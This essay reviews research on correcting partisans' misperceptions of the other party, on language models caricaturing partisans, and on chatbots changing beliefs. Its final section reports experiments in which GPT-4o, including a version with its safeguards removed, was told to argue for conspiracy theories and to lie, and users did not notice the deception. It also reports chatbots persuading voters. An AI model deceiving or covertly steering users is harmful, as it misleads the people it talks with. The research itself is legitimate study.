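Much of the reason to expect larger effects from correcting perceptions came from correlations. Pasek and colleagues found that partisans who most underestimated their opponents' commitment to democracy tended to hold more antidemocratic views themselves. They acknowledge that a third variable, such as dislike of the other party, could produce both. They doubt that dislike is the whole explanation, because the link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. However, they ran their studies shortly after Republicans had lost the presidency and Congress, which may have raised the stakes for that party.

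There is also a plausible theory of how the misperception could do harm. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, a post about research by Alia Braley and her colleagues, describes a "subversion dilemma" in which people who fear that their opponents will undermine democracy become willing to do so first. The fear is largely mistaken. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncommon and nonpartisan* that partisans in some cases estimate their opponents' support for breaking democratic norms at four to five times the true level. If the theory is right, correcting that belief should make people less willing to subvert democracy. Braley's team designed such a correction and entered it in a very large experiment, where it had a clear effect.

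### What the megastudy found

A megastudy tests many treatments at once on the same population, using the same outcome measures. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues invited academics and activists to submit ideas for treatments. They received 252, chose 25 with the help of an expert panel, and tested them on 32,059 American partisans. The treatments were online modules of about eight minutes, according to the University of Rochester's *Research-backed ways to bridge America's political divide*. People in the main control group answered the same questions without completing a module.

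The three main outcomes are scored from 0 to 100. Partisan animosity averages how cold people feel toward out-partisans on the thermometer and how little of 50 cents they give to a stranger from the other party. It leaves out warmth toward one's own party, so it differs from affective polarization. Support for undemocratic practices includes agreement that one's own party should reject the results of elections it loses. Support for partisan violence covers violence by one's own side, for example if the other party wins more races. The control group averaged 68.1 on animosity, 26.5 on undemocratic practices and 10.8 on violence.

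Six of the treatments told people something about what the other party is really like:

- **Democracy.** Participants answered eight questions about whether out-partisans support actions such as using violence to block laws, closing polling stations or rejecting election results. After each guess, they saw the answer from recent surveys.
- **Division.** Participants watched a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side is less extreme on immigration, and dehumanizes them less, than they had expected.
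- **Opportunism.** Participants guessed whether out-partisans would accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, to improve their chances at the next election. They then learned that the average out-partisan would not.
- **Opposition.** Participants guessed how strongly out-partisans would object if the participant's own party sought an advantage, for instance by redrawing voting districts. They then learned that the average objection was weaker than most people think.
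- **Policy chatbot.** Participants told a chatbot where they thought the parties stood on several issues and received the correct answers.
- **Policy overlap.** Participants gave their own views on eight policies and saw after each one how much the two parties' supporters overlap.

The table gives the effects in points, taken from the supplement to *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes*, a 2022 draft by Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues. Negative numbers are reductions, and figures in parentheses are not statistically significant. The last row shows a second control group, whose members read about the three branches of government.

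| Treatment | Partisan animosity | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −6.1 | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Division | −8.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Opportunism | −6.0 | +1.6 | (+0.8) |
| Opposition | −3.0 | (+0.3) | (−0.9) |
| Policy chatbot | −3.3 | (+0.7) | (−0.6) |
| Policy overlap | −3.4 | (+0.7) | (+0.1) |
| Branches of government | −1.8 | (−0.5) | (+0.7) |

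The democracy correction reduced support for undemocratic practices more than any other treatment, by about a fifth of the control group's average. The division video reduced support for violence the most, by about a quarter of the control group's average, which was much lower than its average for undemocratic practices. These results are strong evidence against the view that corrections never change democratic attitudes.

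The other four corrections had no such success. The opportunism correction even increased support for undemocratic practices, although it portrayed the other side favorably. Three more of the 25 treatments also increased this support. Voelkel and colleagues found that the increases came from different political groups in different cases, so a single explanation is unlikely.

All six treatments made people less hostile, but reading about the branches of government also reduced hostility, by 1.8 points. Someone who has just spent several minutes on a civics text may be in a calmer mood than someone who goes straight to rating the other party. Subtracting this effect leaves the policy chatbot with a reduction of about 1.5 points. The most effective way to reduce animosity was a beer commercial rather than a correction. It showed British strangers with opposing views getting to know each other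 and then talking over a drink, and it reduced animosity by 10.5 points.

The violence results fit earlier research. In 2022, Mernyk, Pink, Druckman and Willer reported that partisans became less supportive of violence once they learned that they had exaggerated the other side's support for it. The four researchers also worked on the megastudy, but other teams designed its two successful corrections, so the agreement doesn't come only from one group confirming its own treatment. Voelkel and colleagues cite only one other earlier experimental treatment as having reduced support for partisan violence.

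### A chatbot without a language model

The policy chatbot superficially resembles an early form of synthetic contact. YOUnify, an American organization that works to overcome political divisions, built it with the company CommonAlly. Participants typed where they thought the average Democrat and the average Republican stood on issues such as gun control, immigration and climate change, and after each answer the chatbot showed the correct one with a credible source. They also learned that more than 70% of Americans agree on certain questions about the police, the minimum wage and COVID-19.

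The quiz almost certainly did not use a language model. Such a quiz needs only a list of questions and a stored answer to each, and the researchers describe nothing more. Stanford News (2022) called it "a chatbot quiz", and CommonAlly describes another of its products as a "chatbot survey". The researchers' draft dates from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

This part of the megastudy tested survey facts presented in a chat window. The chat format doesn't seem to have added much, since the policy overlap treatment presented similar facts without a chatbot and had nearly the same effect on animosity. The result also doesn't show what a chatbot could achieve if it could answer questions and explain why people in the other party think as they do.

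The policy facts themselves had disappointing effects. Neither treatment significantly reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. Participants who learned how much the parties overlap on policy also became 1.9 points more opposed to cooperation between them. This may be due to chance, because the researchers estimated many effects, but it does not support the idea that people want compromise once they know how close the parties are.

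### From warmer feelings to support for democracy

Many researchers have assumed that people who dislike their opponents less will also have weaker antidemocratic attitudes. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America* describes the consequences of partisan hostility for American democracy as "hotly debated". The megastudy offers a good test of the assumption, because if hostility drives antidemocratic attitudes, the treatments that reduce hostility most should also tend to reduce those attitudes most.

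Before the results were known, Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics in the field to predict them. Their forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 between the treatments' effects on animosity and their effects on support for undemocratic practices, and the same correlation for support for violence. The actual correlations were 0.25 and −0.02. Participants in one treatment were told that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of polarization and that the news media profit from dividing them. This treatment reduced animosity by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices by 1.5 points.

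The same disconnect appears between individuals. In the control group of the 2022 draft by Voelkel and colleagues, animosity had a correlation of −0.05 with support for undemocratic practices and −0.20 with support for violence. People who disliked the other party more were, if anything, slightly less supportive of violence against it. Careless answering might explain the negative sign, because a respondent who clicks at random will usually report more support for violence than the average of 10.8 and less animosity than the average of 68.1.

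Feelings seem to matter more for voting. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for candidates from their own party who had violated democratic principles (a correlation of 0.56). Voelkel and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to refuse to vote for such a candidate when they dislike the other party less, because refusing helps that party. But the reduction in animosity has to be large. The division video lowered animosity by 8.2 points and had no significant effect on support for undemocratic candidates. The democracy correction lowered animosity by less but reduced support for these candidates by 4.2 points, probably because it changed what people thought of undemocratic practices.

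This is good evidence for the skeptics' doubt about feelings. It also means that feeling warmer after talking with a chatbot is poor evidence that the conversation made anyone more committed to democracy.

### How long the effects last

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting misperceptions, encouraging conversations with opponents, and publicizing party leaders' calls for civility. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. About 75% of the effect was gone after a week, and almost all of it after two, according to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, a summary from Dartmouth, Westwood's university. The average treatment would therefore leave people between one and two points less hostile after a week.

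The megastudy's average was almost the same, at 5.0 points, but the two estimates may not be independent because the later meta-analysis may include the megastudy's treatments. The two teams still describe the size of the effect very differently. Voelkel and colleagues, like Lira Luttges and colleagues, compare it to about eight years of rising animosity, while Holliday and colleagues point out that animosity rose by 7% between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone.

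The megastudy's follow-up was somewhat more encouraging. About two weeks later, 8,644 participants answered the questions again. Of ten treatments that had initially reduced animosity, six still did so significantly, and about 32% of the original effect remained. This is more than the meta-analysis would suggest, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the ten from the most effective treatments, including the seven with the largest initial effects on animosity. In their data, larger effects were more likely to last.

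Effects on democratic attitudes were less durable. The follow-up tested ten initial effects on support for undemocratic practices and violence, and only one remained significant. On average, 7% of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained, compared with 53% of the reduction in support for violence. The initial reduction in support for violence was only two points, so about one point remained.

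Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood tested whether giving people more of the treatment would work better. In one experiment, with 3,500 respondents, they "stacked" several treatments in a single sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither approach made the reduction in hostility substantially larger or longer-lasting.

The booster result is directly relevant to the suggestion by Lira Luttges and colleagues that people could talk to a chatbot repeatedly. Each conversation can cover a new subject, so repeated conversations might lose their effect less quickly than a repeated message or video. But given the booster result, supporters of this approach need to show that it works.

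It is less clear why the effects fade. In *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), Keskintürk argues that a brief treatment brings considerations to mind without changing a person's underlying disposition. On his account, a participant rates Republicans more warmly because she has just been thinking about a reasonable one, and her rating returns to normal when she stops. This would also explain why the effects of repeated treatments don't accumulate.

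Corrections may also change people's minds, only for news and political rhetoric to change them back. Westwood blames political and media systems that reward outrage, and says that efforts to change individuals are up against "a powerful, unending tide". In an experiment reported in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) found that corrections left antidemocratic attitudes unchanged when people also encountered information that challenged the corrections or gave a conflicting account. Partisans encounter such information all the time in ordinary life.

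If Keskintürk is right, even a correction that nobody contradicts will fade. If competing messages cause the fading instead, a correction might last longer in a calmer political environment, or if it prepared people for the objections they were likely to hear.

### Why the results differ

How well a correction works depends a good deal on which belief it corrects. Of the megastudy's six corrections, only the democracy and division treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. Both addressed beliefs that might make opponents seem dangerous, whereas learning that Republicans are closer to Democrats on climate change than they had thought gives Democrats no particular reason to accept an election defeat. Voelkel and colleagues say we should expect corrections to affect only outcomes related to their substance. That rule doesn't explain why the opportunism treatment, which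 concerned how far opponents would go to win, backfired.

Differences in which belief was corrected can't explain the sharpest conflict between the studies, however. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues corrected beliefs about undemocratic practices and found no change in people's own support for them, while the megastudy's democracy correction reduced that support by 5.8 points. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the 5.8-point reduction is about eight times its standard error.

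Some of the difference may come from the strength of the treatment. Participants in the megastudy made eight guesses and learned the correct answer after each one, which is a more forceful way to find out you were wrong than reading a message.

The choice of outcome measure probably also contributed to the effect. In the democracy correction, participants learned that few of their opponents favor rejecting election results, and soon afterward they were asked whether their own party should reject them. Some may have inferred that it would be embarrassing to say yes. Such an effect could still matter, because people take cues about what is acceptable. Dimant and Kimbrough report that You and Lee reduced both affective polarization and support for partisan violence by correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about how much their own side hates the other. But answers that depend on having just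 seen the survey figures are unlikely to last, and only 7% of the effect on undemocratic practices remained after two weeks.

Differences between samples seem less important. Both teams studied American partisans online, and Voelkel and colleagues recruited theirs to match Democrats and Republicans on characteristics such as age and education. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports that corrections also worked in an experiment with 534 state legislators, whose attitudes were less hostile and less antidemocratic than the public's to begin with. Legislators can do more to protect or damage democracy than ordinary voters, so a small change in their attitudes might matter more.

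The megastudy was large enough to detect small effects. With about 1,000 people in each treatment group and more than 5,600 in the main control group, a 1.2-point reduction in animosity was statistically significant. The headline result that 23 of 25 treatments worked is therefore compatible with the skeptics' description of the effects as modest.

Overall, the evidence favors the skeptics' view that corrections change feelings only slightly and briefly. Corrections usually make people a few points less hostile, and most of that change is gone within two weeks. The change in hostility is also a poor guide to people's support for democracy. But corrections probably can affect democratic attitudes, contrary to the skeptics' stronger claim. Correcting beliefs about opponents' respect for democracy can reduce people's own support for undemocratic practices, at least for a short time and when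 nobody disputes the correction.

By this standard, the language-model experiments have mostly targeted less promising beliefs. Lira Luttges and colleagues had their chatbots discuss the environment and immigration, and Kim and colleagues let participants choose a policy issue. A chatbot that discussed whether its party's voters would accept losing an election would address a belief more likely to influence how partisans behave.

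## The case that language models repeat the stereotype

A chatbot that speaks for the other party can correct beliefs only if its portrayal is reasonably close to the truth. Language models learned about Democrats and Republicans from the same kinds of news and online arguments that may have misled people, so they may caricature each party as more extreme or more uniform than its members are. There is good evidence that they do this when they play a partisan, but the evidence is more mixed when researchers ask them for survey estimates. Even a caricature can improve the beliefs of someone whose own picture is less accurate.

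### Why a party label might produce a caricature

People who write a lot about politics are not typical voters, and the Twitter research mentioned earlier found that users prefer to amplify the more extreme members of their own side. A model trained on such text has probably been trained on too much writing from the loudest partisans. The text also identifies people's party mainly when they have a reason to mention it, and Republicans who care about recycling rarely mention their party when they say so.

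*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) provides some evidence of how models represent party internally. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates Republican from Democratic writing. Given one text from each party, a score along this direction would identify the Republican one about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activations' component along this direction as the model wrote systematically changed its output. If a party label in a prompt pushes the activations the same way, a chatbot playing a Republican voter might sound more like a Republican member of Congress. This is speculative, because Tam found the direction using only politicians' tweets.

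The party label itself may be another cause. In Ahler and Sood's account of stereotyping, people overweight traits that are much more common inside a group than outside it. A prompt that names a party and little else gives a model few other traits to work with. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) call a persona "shallow" if the model answers as outsiders imagine a member would, and "deep" if it answers as a real member would. They cite earlier research in which models given a demographic label tended to echo how outsiders talk about the group. A shallow Republican persona would be a bad partner for synthetic contact, because a Democrat who asked it about Republicans would hear how Democrats imagine them.

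### Models' estimates compared with people's

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested this idea with ten questions from the American National Election Study. One question has a seven-point scale from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). Survey respondents had placed themselves and the Democratic and Republican parties on the scale. The researchers asked six models to place the parties too. The models generally put Republicans too far to the right and Democrats too far to the left, and exaggerated more than people did.

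The researchers measured the exaggeration with a number called γ (gamma), using a formula that can be written as

estimated Republican position = true Republican average + γ × (true Republican average − true Democratic average).

An accurate estimate has a γ of 0. The figure was 0.44 on average for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. If Democrats averaged 3.5 on some question and Republicans 4.5, people with that average γ would put Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 at 5.4 and Gemini at 6.2.

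All six models had a higher γ than people, but γ varied widely from question to question. The formula divides the error by the true gap between the parties, so γ can be very large when the parties barely differ on a question.

There is also a mismatch between the question, which was about where "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" stands, and the true averages, which describe where voters placed themselves. Someone who answers with the position of the party's leaders may be right about the leaders and still count as exaggerating. This could account for some of the error in both the human and the model estimates. It is less of a problem for the comparison between them, since people and models answered the same question.

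Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the stereotyping with prompts that warned the models about it, asked them for reasons, or showed them their first answer and asked them to revise it. To score each model, they found the answer that most distinguished a party in its responses, then compared how distinctive the model made that answer with how many party members really give it. GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt, while real survey answers scored 18. But Gemini's score fell to 14 after revision, and two other models were already below 18 without these prompts. The prompts changed the answers, but a lower score doesn't mean that a model's estimate of the average Republican became more accurate.

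### Simulated partisans are too polarized and too alike

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones still seem to have the problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and asked the models the same questions. The table shows the results for a survey about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the models' value divided by the value for real people, so 1 would be a perfect match.

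| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation in answers explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers tested in October 2026, resembled real people least on every measure. Its simulated parties were more than twice as far apart as the real ones, and opinions within each party varied less than half as much. Its simulated voters mostly followed the party line on every issue, whereas real voters often hold a mix of positions that doesn't match any one party's, especially if they pay little attention to politics.

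However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two models answered them separately. This may have made its answers more consistent, so the comparison doesn't prove that more capable models caricature more. The human answers also came from a study published in 2018, and American partisans may have moved further apart since then, but that can't explain all of the exaggeration, because on questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, Qwen still exaggerated the gap by 39% and Gemma by 56%.

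A simulated party can also be too uniform without being too extreme. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o play partisans who rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. They measured hostility as the difference between how a party's members rate themselves and how the other side rates them. The simulated gaps were 1.26 and 1.49 points, compared with about 1.6 for each party among real people. But the simulated answers varied only about half as much as real people's. A learner who talked to several of these personas would get roughly the right idea of the average but little idea of how much party members differ.

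Some models instead understate the hostility between partisans. Kang and colleagues gave short descriptions such as "I am a Republican" to base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. The resulting hostility gap was between 0.05 and 0.69 points, far below the real one. Replacing the descriptions with long invented life stories, written as interview transcripts, brought most models' results closer to people's. The stories worked better when they were longer and when another model had removed contradictions from them.

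In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) also found that the error depends on the model. They had five models choose friends for 100 personas based on survey respondents, then compared the choices with how many Democratic and Republican friends and relatives those respondents had reported. Three models separated the parties too much, and the worst of them, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, was off by more than one point on a five-point scale. The other two mainly chose too few Republican friends for everyone, including Republicans. An overall measure of political segregation would not show this difference, and the same persona often had different mixes of friends in networks with almost the same score.

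### Which details cause the exaggeration

The wording of a persona strongly affects how partisan it becomes. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the 2020 election study and then removed political details in stages. The full version listed the groups and politicians the persona loved or hated, its party, and how it had voted. If a survey respondent had rated a group at 10 or below on the feeling thermometer, the persona was told "you hate" that group.

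With all these details included, the simulated partisans were 15 points more affectively polarized than the real respondents. When the researchers removed the lists of loves and hates, the difference disappeared. But the personas still attributed every good trait to their own party, and every simulated Democrat still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean. Those judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. The election study has no matching trait questions, but real partisans are very unlikely to be unanimous.

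The same details affected how 500 personas interacted on a simulated version of Twitter. Fully described personas formed almost no ties across party lines. When the researchers removed the personas' loves, hates and party labels, such ties became much more common, approaching the 21.5% found among American state legislators on Twitter. However, no version of the personas matched all the real-world figures, and removing enough detail to produce realistic ties made the personas less hostile than real people. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and three other models gave similar results.

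Michailidis and colleagues suggest that models make party identity too salient. A survey records that someone is a Republican but not how often she thinks about it, whereas a model treats the statement as an instruction that always applies. Giving the personas an unrelated interest, with half loving soccer and half hating it, left them just as politically polarized.

The first prompt used by Lira Luttges and colleagues did not include a list of hatreds, which should have helped, but its most informative detail was the party label. Their later, friendlier prompt may have made the chatbot less hostile, but it included no information about what the party's voters believe.

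### Asking about a group instead of playing a member

A model may describe a group more accurately when it estimates the group's answers directly than when it plays one of its members. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches using 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, whom they grouped by race, gender and ideology, from very liberal to very conservative. For each question, GPT-4o-mini either played a member of a group 20 times or estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

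The direct estimate was closer to the group's true average than the role-played answers in 73% of cases, and its average error was smaller by about a tenth of the answer scale. It also gave roughly the right spread of opinion, while the role-played answers were much too uniform. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl found a similar pattern in people when they replaced questions about the "average" partisan with their token method. A chatbot meant to inform people may do better to describe the range of opinion in a party than to pretend to be a typical supporter.

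GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and ideological groups are not the same as parties. Tests that ask the newest models directly about each party's voters seem to be rare. In a related test, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked several models what share of the public viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favorably during the 2024 presidential campaign. Polls showed the public almost evenly split on Harris, but many of the models put her favorable share at 60 to 80% or more. Their errors about Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Models can therefore give badly wrong answers to direct questions about public opinion, even on a subject as heavily polled as a presidential candidate.

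### When a biased guide still helps

The synthetic contact experiments allow a more precise estimate of how much a caricature matters. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked their chatbots the same six questions about green consumption that participants had answered. They then calculated each chatbot's position from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers 1 to 5.

| Group | Real average | Other party's average guess | Chatbot's position |
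|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.728 | 2.16 | 3.084 |
| Democrats | 4.149 | 3.96 | 4.577 |

The real parties were 0.42 points apart and the chatbots were 1.49 points apart, so by this measure the chatbots exaggerated the difference about 3.5 times. They may have expressed milder views in a ten-minute discussion than on the questionnaire.

Whether such a guide helps depends on where the learner starts. Suppose she moves a fraction *w* of the way from her own guess to the guide's position. Call the size of her error *e* and the size of the guide's error *f*. If both err on the same side of the truth, her new error is

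(1 − *w*)*e* + *wf*.

This is smaller than *e* only if *f* is smaller than *e*, so the guide must be closer to the truth than she is.

If the learner and the guide err on opposite sides of the truth, moving toward the guide first brings her closer to the truth and may then take her past it. Her new error is the absolute value of *e* − *w*(*e* + *f*), which is smaller than *e* when *w* is below 2*e*/(*e* + *f*). So a guide can be more wrong than the learner and still help her, as long as she doesn't move too far toward it.

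Democrats' average guess about Republicans was 1.57 points too low, and the Republican chatbot was also too low, by 0.64 points. Any movement toward the chatbot would improve the average guess, but a Democrat who fully accepted its position would still be 0.64 points off. Democrats' individual errors fell from 1.68 points to 1.05, about what we would expect if they moved 60% of the way to the chatbot's position.

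Republicans' average guess about Democrats was 0.19 points too low, while the Democratic chatbot was 0.43 points too high. The researchers' rule that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner doesn't cover this case, because the chatbot was on average more than twice as wrong as the Republicans. The formula for errors on opposite sides gives a limit of 2 × 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.43), or about 0.61. Republicans' average guess would improve if they moved less than 61% of the way toward the chatbot, and it would be almost exactly right if they moved 31% of the way.

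This only partly explains Republicans' gain. Before the conversation, their individual errors averaged 0.70 points, while the error of their average guess was only 0.19, because some people guessed far too low and others too high, and these errors partly canceled out. The chatbot's error of 0.43 was smaller than the typical individual's. Pulling scattered guesses toward any point fairly near the truth usually reduces the average error, although it increases the error of guesses that were already between the truth and that point. If the guesses followed a bell curve, moving them a little over a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's estimate would produce the observed fall from 0.70 to 0.54.

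So the arithmetic can account for the improvement but can't show that the chatbot caused it. The published results give the size of participants' errors after the conversation but not the direction, so we can't tell whether Republicans moved toward the chatbot. Their guesses also improved no more when the chatbot's messages were closer in meaning to the survey questions (a correlation of −0.04). The study had no control group.

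The same arithmetic is a problem for the proposal that people talk to these chatbots repeatedly. Suppose each conversation moves a Republican with the average guess 30% of the remaining distance toward the Democratic chatbot. After one conversation her guess is almost perfect. After two it is 0.13 points too high, and after three it is 0.22 points too high, a larger error than she started with. Democrats' guesses would keep improving, but only until they matched the chatbot's view of Republicans.

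Caricature should also do more harm where people's beliefs are already fairly accurate. Before the 2020 election, partisans' beliefs about how much the other side disliked them were close to the truth, so a chatbot that overstated the other side's hostility could easily make those beliefs worse. Their beliefs about opponents' commitment to democracy were much less accurate, so even a biased chatbot would have more room to improve them.

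### Calibrating chatbots to surveys

The obvious remedy is to adjust chatbots until their positions match survey data. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect this to improve their results but did not test it. Bang and colleagues tested calibration on simulated survey respondents. For each question, they shifted the simulated answers up or down the scale until the totals matched those of real people, while keeping the simulated respondents in the same order. They matched the totals either for the whole population or separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

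After the totals for the whole population were matched, answers on unrelated issues were still 1.54 and 2.43 times as correlated as real people's in the two models for which this result is reported. Matching the totals within each party necessarily removed the exaggerated gap, because it forced simulated Republicans to give the same mix of answers to each question as real ones. But the simulated Republicans still didn't combine their opinions as real Republicans do.

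To address this, the researchers gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, unless it was highly engaged, some lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. In the two open models, these details reproduced the relationships between opinions better than any alternative when the researchers compared personas that were equally consistent over time. In GPT-6.1-Sol, the details helped when the calibration used totals for the whole population, but another method did better when the calibration used totals for each party.

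This correction would be harder to apply to conversation, because Bang and colleagues adjusted numerical answers after the model had produced them, and text can't be adjusted that way. A developer could instead put the survey figures in the chatbot's instructions, but might have to do so for every subject. In the simulations, telling a persona that it disagreed with its party on one issue didn't affect its answers on issues that the prompt left out. A chatbot given accurate figures on the environment might still give a stereotyped account of a party's views on guns.

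On questions that surveys cover, a better-calibrated chatbot could make people's guesses substantially more accurate. If Democrats moved 60% of the way toward a perfectly calibrated Republican chatbot, their average guess would be off by 0.63 points, compared with 1.01 points for the chatbot in the study. Republicans who moved the same fraction of the way would be off by 0.08 points instead of 0.18. These estimates assume that people would follow a more moderate chatbot as readily as an exaggerated one. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of the two chatbots and measuring their guesses before and after the conversation.

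## The case that a tool able to correct beliefs can also steer them

A developer who can make a chatbot describe Republican voters as a survey does can also make it describe them differently. Critics who raise this point worry because they accept that conversations with AI change beliefs. Chatbots seem to change people's opinions mainly by giving them many factual claims that look relevant. Few people can check those claims during a conversation, so false or one-sided ones may work as well as accurate ones. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions could therefore steer users, which means changing their political opinions without their asking or noticing.

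### From debunking conspiracy theories to promoting them

Much of the hope that chatbots can correct beliefs comes from a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained it to a language model, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Conspiracy believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so a method that works on them might well work on people who merely misjudge the other party.

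Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot can still reduce belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are available. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, they recruited 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about it. They repeated the experiment with 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chatbot that discussed something unrelated, one that argued against participants' theories reduced their belief by 7.0 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second.

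Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so compared with conversations about older theories, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on advice to be cautious and wait for credible sources. Effects on beliefs about later events were mixed. People from the Trump experiment were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden, but people from the Kirk experiment were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

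These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to calm rumors during a crisis. They also illustrate the critics' worry, because the researchers told the model which way to persuade people before much was known about the first gunman. If one of the theories had turned out to be true, a model following the same instructions would presumably have talked people out of a correct belief.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this worry in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its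 safeguards and allowed it to lie. Participants' belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results in the second experiment, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to.

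Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbot was misleading them. In both experiments, they thought the chatbot that promoted the theory had better arguments and more new information than the one that argued against it, and they rated it no more biased. They also found it less adversarial, perhaps because they had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

The false beliefs were easy to remove. In a second conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes and included an admission of deception, which a real propagandist would be unlikely to make. Since the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, we don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

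### Persuading voters

Political opinions involve values as well as facts, so they might be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in three national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans, for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre with 1,530 Canadians, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki with 2,118 Poles. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

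The table shows how far apart the two opposing chatbots left people on that scale, after adjusting for their initial preferences. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some of the chatbots not to use facts and evidence.

| Country | Difference between opposing chatbots | Difference when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
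| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the chatbots had "not a huge effect" on American voters, but a substantially bigger one than he would expect from campaign ads. They mostly persuaded people who had opposed the candidate the chatbot argued for. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points.

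Americans probably had firmer opinions of their candidates than Canadians and Poles did. A fourth experiment supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many people have no settled view. Among the 193 participants without a strong position, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 23 points more favorable to the measure than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote.

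Feelings toward the parties did not always change along with preferences. In the United States, people felt equally warm toward Democrats and equally warm toward Republicans whichever chatbot they had talked to. But Canadians whose chatbot had argued for Poilievre, the Conservative leader, were 3.9 points warmer toward Conservatives than those whose chatbot had argued for Carney. In Poland, each chatbot left people about 5 points warmer toward its own candidate's voters than the rival chatbot did. This is close to the average effect that Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found for treatments designed to reduce hostility, although the Polish figure is the gap between two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. A chatbot that campaigns for a candidate can evidently also change how people feel about a party's voters.

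It is less certain how long the effects on voters last. More than a month later, about a third of the effect on American voters remained, according to an analysis that related each person's immediate change to their later change. Because this analysis did not compare randomly assigned groups, its estimate could include influences other than the chatbot, although Lin and colleagues think this unlikely because the first two ratings were only minutes apart. When they compared the groups directly, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and it was not statistically significant.

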